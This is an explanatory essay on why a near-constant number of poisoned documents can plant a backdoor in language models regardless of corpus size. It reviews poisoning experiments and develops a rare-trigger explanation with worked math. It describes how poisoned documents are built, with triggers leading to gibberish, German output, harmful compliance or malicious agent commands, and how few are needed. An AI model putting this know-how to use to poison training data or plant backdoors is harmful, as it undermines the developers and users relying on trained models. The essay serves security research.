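# Why clean pretraining data does little to dilute a backdoor tied to a rare trigger

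## Poisoned training data and the result that needs explaining

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Large language models are exposed to this attack because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, a kind of poisoning in which a string chosen by the attacker triggers the planted behavior. They found that the amount of ordinary text in the training data hardly mattered, although one would expect a handful of planted documents to have less effect as the ordinary text around them grows. Readers of the study soon proposed an explanation based on how rare the attacker's string is.

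### How a language model learns in pretraining

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. If a string has no token of its own, the tokenizer splits it into several more common ones.

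Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which developers train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the corpus. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the training software computes a loss, −log p. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts the text about as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens.

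The software then works out the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The batch is the group of text sequences that the software processes together before each step, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. (Real training runs use a more elaborate rule that also keeps a running average of past gradients. The simple form is close enough for what follows.)

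Souly's team ran some of their experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of models. Its full pretraining run has 143,000 batches, each with 1,024 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. Developers typically go through a corpus about once, so most documents contribute to only one update. If someone scattered 250 documents at random through a run of this length, one would appear in roughly every 570th batch, as one sequence among 1,024, with hundreds of updates from other text before the next. It is hard to see how so few documents, spread so thinly, could leave any trace.

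### Triggers and backdoors

A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker wrote or altered, and all other training documents are clean. In the attacks discussed here, the attacker uses poisoned documents to try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the trained model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

The mildest example is a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears in its input. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents continues ordinary text fluently, but produces nonsense if a user adds the trigger to the end of the same text. Anthropic, the AI company where three of the study's thirteen authors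 worked, gave two reasons for choosing this backdoor. Its aim is clear and measurable, and researchers can check for it during pretraining by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, by contrast, usually shows up reliably only after further training on the coding task.

The training software computes the loss on a poisoned document and updates the weights just as it does for any other document. Early in training, the model assigns high probability to sensible prose after the trigger, as it does after almost any string, so the random tokens that follow produce a very high loss. Training can lower that loss by making the model assign roughly equal probability to every token after the trigger, and only there, and this learned behavior is the backdoor.

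Researchers describe a backdoor with a few standard rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the same share for inputs that contain a string similar to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example that shows why one rate is not enough. During fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, a pretrained model learns to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the input begins with a short, odd phrase, however, the model agrees with the user. A working backdoor of this kind has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. Because the model behaves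 normally without the phrase, an owner who wanted to find it by testing would have to guess it.

The use of odd strings as triggers predates the 2025 study. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces backdoors to research on image classifiers, and lists rare tokens among the usual triggers for text, along with inserted sentences, single-character changes, and particular writing styles or sentence structures. An explanation that relies on rarity will fit some of these much better than others, because a writing style used as a trigger also appears in many clean documents.

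### Poison count and poison share

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents a model has trained on. The poison share is poisoned text as a fraction of all its training text. If the corpus doubles and the attacker adds nothing, the count stays the same and the share halves.

For a long time researchers had little reason to distinguish the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training data. Replacing some examples in a fixed fine-tuning dataset for a classifier changes both at once. Most researchers reported the share. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), for example, defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. According to Souly and colleagues, none of the earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining that they reviewed had examined how the mixture of clean and poisoned data affects the attack's success. Work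 on pretraining had the same gap. A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so the corpus did not grow with the model.

It also seems intuitive that the share of poisoned data should matter, because training averages over a great deal of text. If the clean and poisoned parts pull in opposite directions, the ratio between them should decide the outcome. Even after the 2025 result appeared, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, insisted that the amount of bad data relative to the whole is what matters, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. Another commenter replied that the study had found the opposite.

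The assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the pretraining data made large models look safer than small ones, because developers train large models on more text. A widely used rule from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers call a model that follows it Chinchilla-optimal. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the text would need 12 million poisoned tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one. Poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so those totals equal about 7,000 and 155,000 documents. For the largest commercial models, the attack begins to look impractical, but only if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data.

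### The 2025 result and the proposed explanation

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. About 250 poisoned documents planted the gibberish backdoor in all of them, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus, predicted whether the attack worked.

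The explanation examined here starts from the fact that only the poisoned documents contain the trigger. Each of them trains the model to produce gibberish after that string, and no clean document shows sensible text following it. A clean page about plumbing or tax law therefore gives the model no direct reason to change what it predicts after the trigger, so it supplies no contrary gradient (a weight update from clean data that makes the triggered behaviour less likely). If the developers add a billion such pages, the poisoned share of the data shrinks, but the evidence about the trigger stays the same. On this account, that is why there is no dilution (a fall in the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents as clean data is added). By contrast, if an attacker wants a model to name the wrong capital of France, thousands of clean documents name the right one and train against the attack,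 and adding clean text brings more of them.

### Where the explanation comes from

The study does not explain its result this way. In their introduction, Souly and colleagues write that larger models train on more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but that they also learn from fewer examples, and they cite earlier work on how model performance scales with size. This explanation differs because it grants that clean data dilutes the poison and supposes that large models' greater ability to learn makes up for it. Anthropic's summary for general readers stresses that the number of poisoned samples matters and the percentage does not, but it offers no mechanism. The same is true of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a short announcement by Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study. Later work has sometimes treated the regularity as a cause.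 *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, uses the near-constant number itself to explain why small amounts of poison work.

The rare-trigger argument came from readers. Within hours of the study's appearance on Hacker News, a commenter called SoftTalker wrote that the result makes sense if the trigger is very rare in the training data, since the size of the corpus is then irrelevant. Another was surprised that the authors "didn't point this out more explicitly". In the thread reproduced by frontpage, wongarsu compared this to fine-tuning, reasoning that whoever provides the only examples of a phrase controls what the model does after it, so pretraining should need about as many examples as fine-tuning does. A self-described non-practitioner objected that each example probably moves the weights more in fine-tuning, which would make the pretraining number higher. A commenter called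 a-dub predicted that the number of examples needed would be low when the trigger only ever precedes junk and much higher when the trigger is a word as common as "a".

These comments make two separate claims. SoftTalker and wongarsu make a claim about the data, that no clean example contradicts the backdoor. ComplexSystems makes a claim about the weights, that a response to such a rare string can develop without disturbing anything else the model does. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Every document updates the same weights, so training on unrelated text might still wear the backdoor away, an effect known as interference.

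Another commenter, sfink, observed that the study tested "non-contended poisoning", in which the attacker has no competition for the trigger, and left open how many documents an attacker would need if clean text also used the trigger. A reply illustrated the point with a one-step Markov chain, a very simple language model that predicts the next word only from how often each word has followed the current one. If the trigger appears once in the training data and gibberish follows it, the chain always produces gibberish after the trigger. Adding one example in which sensible text follows the trigger lowers the probability of gibberish to one half. Text without the trigger changes neither probability, however much of it there is. The reply conceded that a neural network is far more complicated than a table of counts.

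All of these contributors wrote under pseudonyms, and one described his version as "pure musings". No known signed statement by a researcher argues for the rare-trigger explanation of this result, so the case for it has to rest on its logic and how well it fits the experiments.

Another explanation, given in the study's introduction, is that large models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Some readers saw the result as ordinary scaling, since a larger model trained on more text learns more facts without needing more examples of each. Gibberish may also be so unlike normal text, and so easy to learn, that the number of poisoned documents needed to teach it is a poor guide to subtler behaviours. Based on experiments that packed many poisoned documents into each batch, Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.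 Clean data may even help the model learn the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed for fine-tuning that clean examples with the same task and format can teach a model which feature of the poisoned examples is the trigger.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and when models grow in step with their corpora, the first makes nearly the same prediction as the rare-trigger argument. Their predictions differ when the model stays the same size and only the amount of clean text changes. Extra clean text should then weaken the backdoor if the attack succeeds in large models because they learn better. But if the model learns nothing about the trigger from clean text, the backdoor should form after about the same number of poisoned documents as before.

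## Experiments that separate the number of poisoned documents from their share

To test whether clean text dilutes a backdoor, researchers must keep the number of poisoned documents fixed while adding clean text. Souly and colleagues did this first with models they trained from scratch, then with a half-trained model they continued training, and finally with two finished chat models.

### Pretraining from scratch

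In the main experiment, the team trained models with 600 million (600M), 2 billion (2B), 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on its Chinchilla-optimal corpus. To vary the amount of clean text at a fixed model size, they also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the optimal amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

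To check for the backdoor, the team took 300 excerpts from documents outside the training data and had each model continue every excerpt twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. They then calculated the average perplexity per token of the continuations, which in these runs was around 10 to 50 for fluent text and in the hundreds for gibberish. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is clearly damaged by that point. The cutoff is a judgement call, but the successful runs ended far above it.

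Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600M model's optimal corpus and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. If the attack had needed 0.0035% of the corpus at every size, poisoning the 13B model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

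The failed runs strengthen the case against a minimum share. In the 600M model, the backdoor did not form when 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0028% of the halved corpus, but it did form when 250 made up about 0.0018% of the doubled corpus. In the 2B model, it did not form at about 0.0008% but did at about 0.0005%. A minimum share cannot explain why the backdoor formed only at the lower share in each pair. The greater ability of larger models cannot explain it either, because both runs in each pair used the same model size.

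Anthropic also published charts that plot the perplexity of each model's output against the number of poisoned documents it had processed during training. The 600M and 2B models began to produce gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on the halved, optimal or doubled corpus. The last column of the table below gives approximate readings from these learning curves. The shares are calculated by division because the study does not state them.

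| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Poison share with 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6, 12, 24 | 0.007%, 0.0035%, 0.0018% | 150–250 |
| 2B | 20, 40, 80 | 0.0021%, 0.0011%, 0.0005% | 100–200 |
| 7B | 140 | 0.0003% | 100–150 |
| 13B | 260 | 0.00016% | 100–150 |

For the 600M model, 250 poisoned documents were barely enough. On the optimal corpora, it ended with the weakest backdoor of the four models, although its poison share was the highest. Its perplexity increase was about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models ended with increases between about 355 and 460.

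### How fast the required number could still grow

The experiments used only three counts of poisoned documents. They show that the required number lies between 100 and 250 for every corpus tested, but it could still increase with corpus size within that range. The estimates that follow are not in the study, but they use only its published results.

Suppose the required number grows in proportion to the corpus size raised to some power a. For the smallest corpus, 6 billion tokens, the number was above 100. For the largest, 260 billion tokens, it was at most 250. The corpus grew 43-fold while the required number grew by less than a factor of 2.5, so

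43^a < 2.5, which gives a < log 2.5 / log 43 ≈ 0.24

This rules out an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, for which a would be 1. It also rules out the required number of documents growing with the square root of the corpus, which would have multiplied it by 6.6. Slower growth remains possible. But even if a were 0.24 and the trend continued, a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times the size of the 13B model's, would require about three times as many documents, or fewer than 800.

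The learning curves narrow the range further, though their values can only be read approximately from a chart. In the 500-document runs on optimal corpora, perplexity started to climb in all four models after 20 to 25% of training, when each had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the case least favourable to a constant number, the 600M model started at 100 and the 13B model at 125. The required number would then have grown by a quarter while the corpus grew 22-fold, an exponent of about 0.07. In the 250-document runs, the number did not grow between those two models. The 600M model started to produce gibberish after nearly 190 poisoned documents, and the 13B model after about 140 to 150.

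Both estimates compare models of different sizes, so the larger models' greater ability to learn could be hiding an effect of the extra clean text. The runs on halved and doubled corpora avoid this problem but cover a narrower range. The widest contrast for the 600M model is between 500 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens and 250 in 24 billion. The first has 12 million tokens of clean text per poisoned document and the second has 96 million, eight times as many.

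If the required number of poisoned documents rose with the square root of the clean text seen so far, the more diluted run would have needed eight times as many, because a model that needs more poisoned documents also sees more clean text before it reaches that number. If the number rose with the cube root, the run would have needed nearly three times as many. In the charts, the backdoor emerged between about 150 and 250 poisoned documents in all the 600M runs, a spread of less than a factor of two, and between about 100 and 200 in the 2B runs. For a model of fixed size, the results therefore fit the rare-trigger argument, which predicts no growth, but they also fit slow growth, up to roughly the fourth root of the amount of clean text.

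### Varying the mixture in a half-trained model

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poison shares by resuming the training of an existing model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Its developers had released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The team started from the checkpoint at the halfway point, after 71,000 batches, and trained for 300 more batches with poisoned sequences mixed in.

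They also chose a different backdoor, one that makes the model switch from English to German. Each poisoned sequence contained English text, a trigger of three Latin-looking words at a random position, and then a German translation of the next 300 tokens. The gibberish backdoor only has to break the model's output, whereas this one has to make the model produce a different kind of well-formed text. The team could also measure it during pretraining. They could not have done this with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model without safety training tends to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text anyway.

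The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at different rates had about the same attack success rate after training on the same number of poisoned sequences, even though a run at 0.1% had by then processed 50 times as much text as a run at 5%. Training with densely poisoned batches was an exception and required somewhat more poisoned sequences. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high in the models the team checked, so the models had learned to respond to the trigger and had not just become more likely to write German.

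Another test varied the amount of clean text that came before the poison. The team took checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned sequences, at the same learning rate. All three reached a high ASR after about four batches, although the last model had seen four times as much clean text as the first. The extra 200 billion tokens of clean text apparently did not make this backdoor harder to plant.

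Even the lowest poisoning rate in the Pythia runs, 0.1%, is high for pretraining. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 sequences contains one poisoned sequence on average, so the model sees the trigger at nearly every update. The poison share in the 13B model's corpus was several hundred times lower. The Pythia results therefore extend the finding to a second behaviour and to much higher shares, but they do not test long stretches of clean training between poisoned documents. The 72 models trained from scratch provide evidence on that.

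### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The team next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training data combined ordinary harmless instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples in which a harmful question followed by the trigger got a harmful answer. The team shuffled datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR, and making the dataset 100 times larger had little effect. The models still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a phrase similar to it.

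However, only the harmless part of the data varied independently of the poison. The team always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a dataset with 100 poisoned examples had 100 refusals whether it contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Refusals oppose the backdoor more directly than harmless instructions do, because they pair the same kind of question with the opposite answer. The Llama runs therefore show that a large number of harmless instructions does not weaken the backdoor, but not what would happen if refusals outnumbered poisoned examples by a hundred to one, or if some of the refusals came after the trigger.

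Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of harmless data again made little difference, although this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not determine why it needed more, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models.

A second version of the language-switching test used GPT-3.5-turbo. Every clean example was a question with an English answer, and every poisoned example was a question with the trigger and a German answer. The clean examples thus trained the model to answer in English on the same task that the attacker had poisoned, and their number grew from about 900 to nearly 100,000. The ASR passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. This is better evidence for the rare-trigger argument than the Llama result, because the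 added clean data was relevant to the backdoor and lacked only the trigger. However, there were only one to three runs per setting, and the clean questions were much less varied than web text.

At least one other group has since seen the same pattern in fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. They found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor formed, and that none formed with fewer than 750.

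### The fitted curves

To summarise the trends, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple mathematical operations for a formula that fits the data. Let n be the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the program found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Without any poison, β is 0, the exponent is 1, and the ASR is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so the exponent shrinks and the ASR climbs towards 1. A larger dataset lowers the starting point, which means that the climb takes longer. Solving for β gives the number of poisoned examples that a chosen ASR requires:

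β = log( log(n/2) / log(1/ASR) ) / log(1/0.9)

The required number of poisoned examples grows like log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so squaring the dataset's size adds only a fixed number of them. For an attack success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the required number by about 16%. The formula for Llama has the same form with slightly different constants.

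The formula's growth rate is more reliable than its absolute numbers. It predicts that an ASR of 80% takes 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding in the constant may explain much of the gap, since 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 to 63.

For the Pythia runs, the formula does not contain n at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

According to this fit, corpus size makes no difference in pretraining. The formula gives an ASR of about 90% when β is 4, which matches the results only if β counts whole batches of poison, not single sequences. The formula describes poison added to an existing model, and the team did not fit a curve to the 72 models trained from scratch.

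The team warn that many functions look alike over the range they studied, and that including or leaving out a few data points can change which formula the program finds. The formula also depends on which operations the program may use. For example, a 16% rise over a hundredfold increase in data would also fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.03. The two formulas give nearly the same answers for the datasets in the study and differ noticeably only for much larger ones, so neither can safely be used to predict results for corpora of trillions of tokens.

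### Evidence from 2026

In its summary of the 2025 study, Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the from-scratch experiment with models above 13 billion parameters, but two 2026 papers are relevant to how far the result extends.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behaviour than gibberish. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a malicious command whenever a rare string appeared in its input. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, the 4B agent issued the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. That figure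 comes from a single run, and the scoring favours the attacker because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts contained the command. At a poisoning rate 20 times higher, the result was 0.8%, a drop that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

These runs are consistent with the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share does not. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so count and share changed together, and Hu and colleagues measured the final result after several rounds of clean post-training that the 2025 gibberish models did not have. But the runs make it unlikely that 250 documents would be enough for every kind of backdoor.

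The other paper, *ToxScreen* (2026), covers models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and reports no clear pattern by size. A backdoor that made models misclassify their input worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but succeeded only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. A second backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. These results do not separate the number of poisoned examples from their share, but they suggest that the similar learning curves in the 2025 study, which came from one kind of model and one simple behaviour, may not carry over to other model families.

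## What clean documents can teach about a trigger they never contain

Extra clean text made little difference in the 2025 experiments, but they do not show why. The rare-trigger argument is a possible explanation. It is strongest for a model that stores its predictions in a table, which is much simpler than a neural network. We can trace each update to the table by hand and see that a clean document has no effect on the backdoor.

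### A language model as a table of scores

Picture a table with one row for each context (the text that comes before the next token) and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each cell holds a score s(x, j), which is higher the more likely token j is after context x. The model turns a row of scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total for the row:

p(j | x) = exp s(x, j) / sum over all tokens i of exp s(x, i)

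Suppose a training document has token y after context x. The loss at that position is −log p(y | x), and its derivative gives the gradient for every cell in the table:

- p(y | x) − 1 for the token that came next
- p(j | x) for any other token j in the same row
- 0 for every cell in every other row

A step against this gradient raises the score of the token that came next by the learning rate times 1 − p(y | x) and lowers the other scores in the row in proportion to their probabilities. The other rows don't change, because p(y | x) doesn't depend on their scores. A document therefore changes only the rows of the contexts it contains.

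If one row belongs to the trigger, each poisoned document raises the scores for gibberish in that row. A clean page about tax law changes the rows for the phrases it contains and leaves the trigger's row unchanged.

The update rule averages over the batch, so clean sequences that share a batch with a poisoned one shrink its effect, but by the same factor however long the run is. If developers add clean text without changing the batch size, they get more batches, and a batch with a poisoned document contains no more clean text than before.

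The argument depends on what counts as a context. If a row stood only for the last token, clean documents could train the trigger's row too, because a tokenizer may split a bracketed trigger into pieces that end with a closing bracket, and closing brackets are common on web pages. If a row stood for all the preceding text, the backdoor would not work. Each poisoned document opens with a different excerpt, so each would train its own row, and a user who typed the trigger after a new sentence would land on a row that no document had trained. The argument therefore needs a table with a single row for all texts that contain the trigger. This is a generous assumption, because the table then responds to the trigger in any surroundings by construction, whereas a network has to learn to do so from the poisoned documents.

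Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how fast a similar table learns. Theirs has one row per preceding token and uses squared error in place of −log p. Each row is then a separate problem. The best row lists how often each token follows that context in the data, and each step of gradient descent removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the learning rate times the frequency of the context. A context that never occurs has frequency zero, so its row never moves. A context that fills k of the corpus's n positions has frequency k/n. With learning rate η, the fraction of the original error left after t steps is

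(1 − ηk/n)^t

The poison share seems to have returned, because for the trigger's row k/n is essentially that share. But a model that goes through the corpus once, in batches of B positions, takes t = n/B steps, and then

(1 − ηk/n)^(n/B) ≈ e^(−ηk/B)

The corpus size n cancels because doubling the clean text halves the average progress per step and doubles the number of steps. Kunstner and Bach compute each step over the whole dataset and do not make this last argument, but it shows how the share of poisoned documents can set the speed of learning while their number sets the result.

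### The best possible prediction after the trigger

The same conclusion follows from asking what a perfectly trained model would predict, without following the updates. Suppose the trigger occurs k times in poisoned documents, with gibberish after it each time, and c times in clean documents, with ordinary text after it each time. Group all continuations into these two outcomes and let p be the probability of gibberish. The total loss on the trigger's row is

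−k log p − c log(1 − p)

This is lowest where k/p = c/(1 − p), which gives

p = k/(k + c)

The formula does not depend on the rest of the corpus. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, c is 0 and the best prediction after the trigger is gibberish with probability 1, whether the corpus has a billion tokens or a trillion.

A similar formula holds for models that have no rows. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied classifiers trained on a mixture in which a fraction ρ of the examples carries the trigger and the attacker's label. Let a be how often clean data produce a particular input and b how often poisoned data do. It follows from their definitions that the ideal classifier gives the attacker's label a weight of

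ρb / (ρb + (1 − ρ)a)

If clean data never produce that input, a is 0 and the weight is 1 for any share above zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends on how well the trigger separates poisoned from clean inputs. Their theorems cover triggers of any size if clean data do not vary at all in the direction of the trigger.

Wang and colleagues' theorems assume a fixed poisoned share, but the 2025 experiments kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while their share shrank. The theorems bound the error on triggered inputs by the error on the whole poisoned dataset divided by the poisoned share, ρ = k/n, plus a term that vanishes when the separation is complete. Here k is the number of poisoned documents and n is the size of the corpus. If the overall error falls in proportion to 1/n, the bound becomes a constant divided by k, and the corpus size cancels again. If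 the error falls more slowly, say as 1/√n, the bound gets looser as the corpus grows. A loose upper bound does not show that the attack fails, so the theory does not settle whether a backdoor can succeed with a vanishing share. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm, and leave the analysis to future work.

The formula k/(k + c) also has an obvious problem as an account of real models. With c = 0 it gives certainty for any k, even a single poisoned document, yet 100 documents were not enough in the gibberish experiments. sfink, the Hacker News commenter who raised the question of contended triggers, was surprised that it took as many as 250 documents, since models presumably know things that only a handful of training documents mention. For the harder task of making an agent issue a malicious command, Hu and colleagues found that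 250 documents with a rare-string trigger had no effect on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in one run each. An unopposed trigger is therefore not enough by itself. The formula describes where training would end up if it went on long enough. Working out how far a given number of examples moves the model towards that point takes a separate calculation.

### How many examples it takes to move one row

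The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. The trigger's row has two outcomes, gibberish and ordinary text, so a single score s fixes the probability of gibberish, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score starts at −7, which gives gibberish a probability of about 0.09% after the trigger. Each poisoned example raises the score by 0.1(1 − p), the gradient step from the table with a learning rate of 0.1.

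While p is small, each example adds almost the full 0.1. The steps shrink as p grows, because there is less loss left to remove. Raising the score by one unit takes about 10(1 + e^s) examples, and adding these up from −7 gives the number needed to reach any score s:

k ≈ 10(s + e^s + 7)

This gives 80 examples at s = 0, where p is 50%, and about 180 at s = 2.2, where p is 90%.

| Poisoned examples seen | Probability of gibberish after the trigger |
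|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 180 | 90% |
| 250 | 94% |

The row reaches 50% at the 80th poisoned document regardless of the amount of clean text, because the score does not change between poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through 12 billion tokens, there is one every 48 million tokens, and the row reaches 50% after about 3.8 billion tokens. Spreading the same documents through 260 billion tokens puts them roughly a billion tokens apart, so the row reaches 50% after about 83 billion.

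The curve also has a threshold. The first fifty examples raise the probability only to 11%, and the next fifty raise it to 69%. The threshold's location depends on the starting score and the step size. Halving the step size would double all the counts, and starting at −14 would put the 50% point at 150 examples. The threshold resembles the one in the gibberish experiments, but the match means little because a different starting score or step size would have moved it.

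The starting score of −7 assumes that the model already favours ordinary text over gibberish after the trigger. In a true table, the trigger's row would start with no preference, because nothing has trained it. A real network has learned this preference from clean documents, and more clean training might strengthen it. In this example, a tenfold drop in the starting probability of gibberish lowers the score by 2.3 and so adds about 23 examples to the 80 already required. More clean text could therefore raise the required number very slowly, and the 2025 results do not rule this out.

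When a clean document does contain the trigger, it lowers the same score by 0.1p. At p = 50%, one clean occurrence cancels one poisoned example. At 90%, a clean occurrence lowers the score by 0.09 and a poisoned example raises it by only 0.01, so one clean occurrence cancels nine poisoned examples. The two effects balance when k(1 − p) = cp, which again gives p = k/(k + c).

### A trigger that sometimes occurs by chance

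As a second example, suppose the trigger does appear in clean text, but only once per billion tokens. Rates this low are common in language. Kunstner and Bach estimate that with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the rarest token would follow itself no more than about once per billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents in each of the four corpora that Souly and colleagues matched to their models, the best possible prediction after the trigger would be as follows.

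| Clean tokens (billions) | Clean occurrences of the trigger | Poisoned fraction of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 95% |
| 40 | 40 | 86% |
| 140 | 140 | 64% |
| 260 | 260 | 49% |

An attacker who wanted 95% in the largest corpus would need about 5,400 documents, which is the number that a fixed poison share also implies. This is no coincidence. If the trigger occurs r times per token in a corpus of N tokens, then c = rN, and

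k/(k + rN) = 1/(1 + rN/k)

depends only on the ratio of k to N. For any trigger with a natural rate above zero, share is what matters in the end. A fixed count appears to be enough only while rN is small compared with k, and in this example the two become equal at 250 billion tokens. For a trigger that clean text contains once per 20 billion tokens, 250 documents would still make up 95% of the occurrences in the largest corpus.

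The gibberish experiments show no such decline. The 13-billion-parameter model's backdoor was at least as strong as the 600-million-parameter model's, although a table with these numbers would have dropped from 95% to 49%. Either the trigger appeared in the clean text much less often than once per billion tokens, or the larger models made up for the clean occurrences in some other way.

Behaviours without a trigger are the opposite case, because clean text contains many of the contexts in which they appear. Take the wrong capital of France again, and suppose that clean text states the right one once per million tokens. In 12 billion tokens there are 12,000 correct statements, so 250 false ones are 2% of the total. In 260 billion tokens they are 0.1%. The attacker needs a large enough share of these statements, so adding clean text does dilute the poison.

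A rare trigger has a drawback for the attacker, though, as a commenter called dweinus pointed out in the Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage. The attack can only do harm if someone includes the trigger in the finished model's input, and ordinary users have no reason to type it.

### What the argument assumes

The zero in the table calculation depends on three assumptions: the trigger is absent from clean text, training passes over the data once, and contexts with the trigger share no parameters with contexts that lack it.

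Researchers who have the corpus can check whether the trigger is absent by counting its occurrences. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool that counts any string of tokens in a very large body of text. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 2.7 terabytes for the 380 billion tokens of the Pile, an open corpus. On RedPajama, with 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The tool can also retrieve the documents that contain a string, which would show what follows it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a different index to search still larger collections, on the scale of the internet, and *Cascade* (2026) aims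 to build the index on graphics processors.

An n-gram language model is a table of these same counts. It estimates the probability of the next token by dividing the count of the string that ends in that token by the count of the same string without it. For the trigger followed by gibberish, this ratio is k/(k + c).

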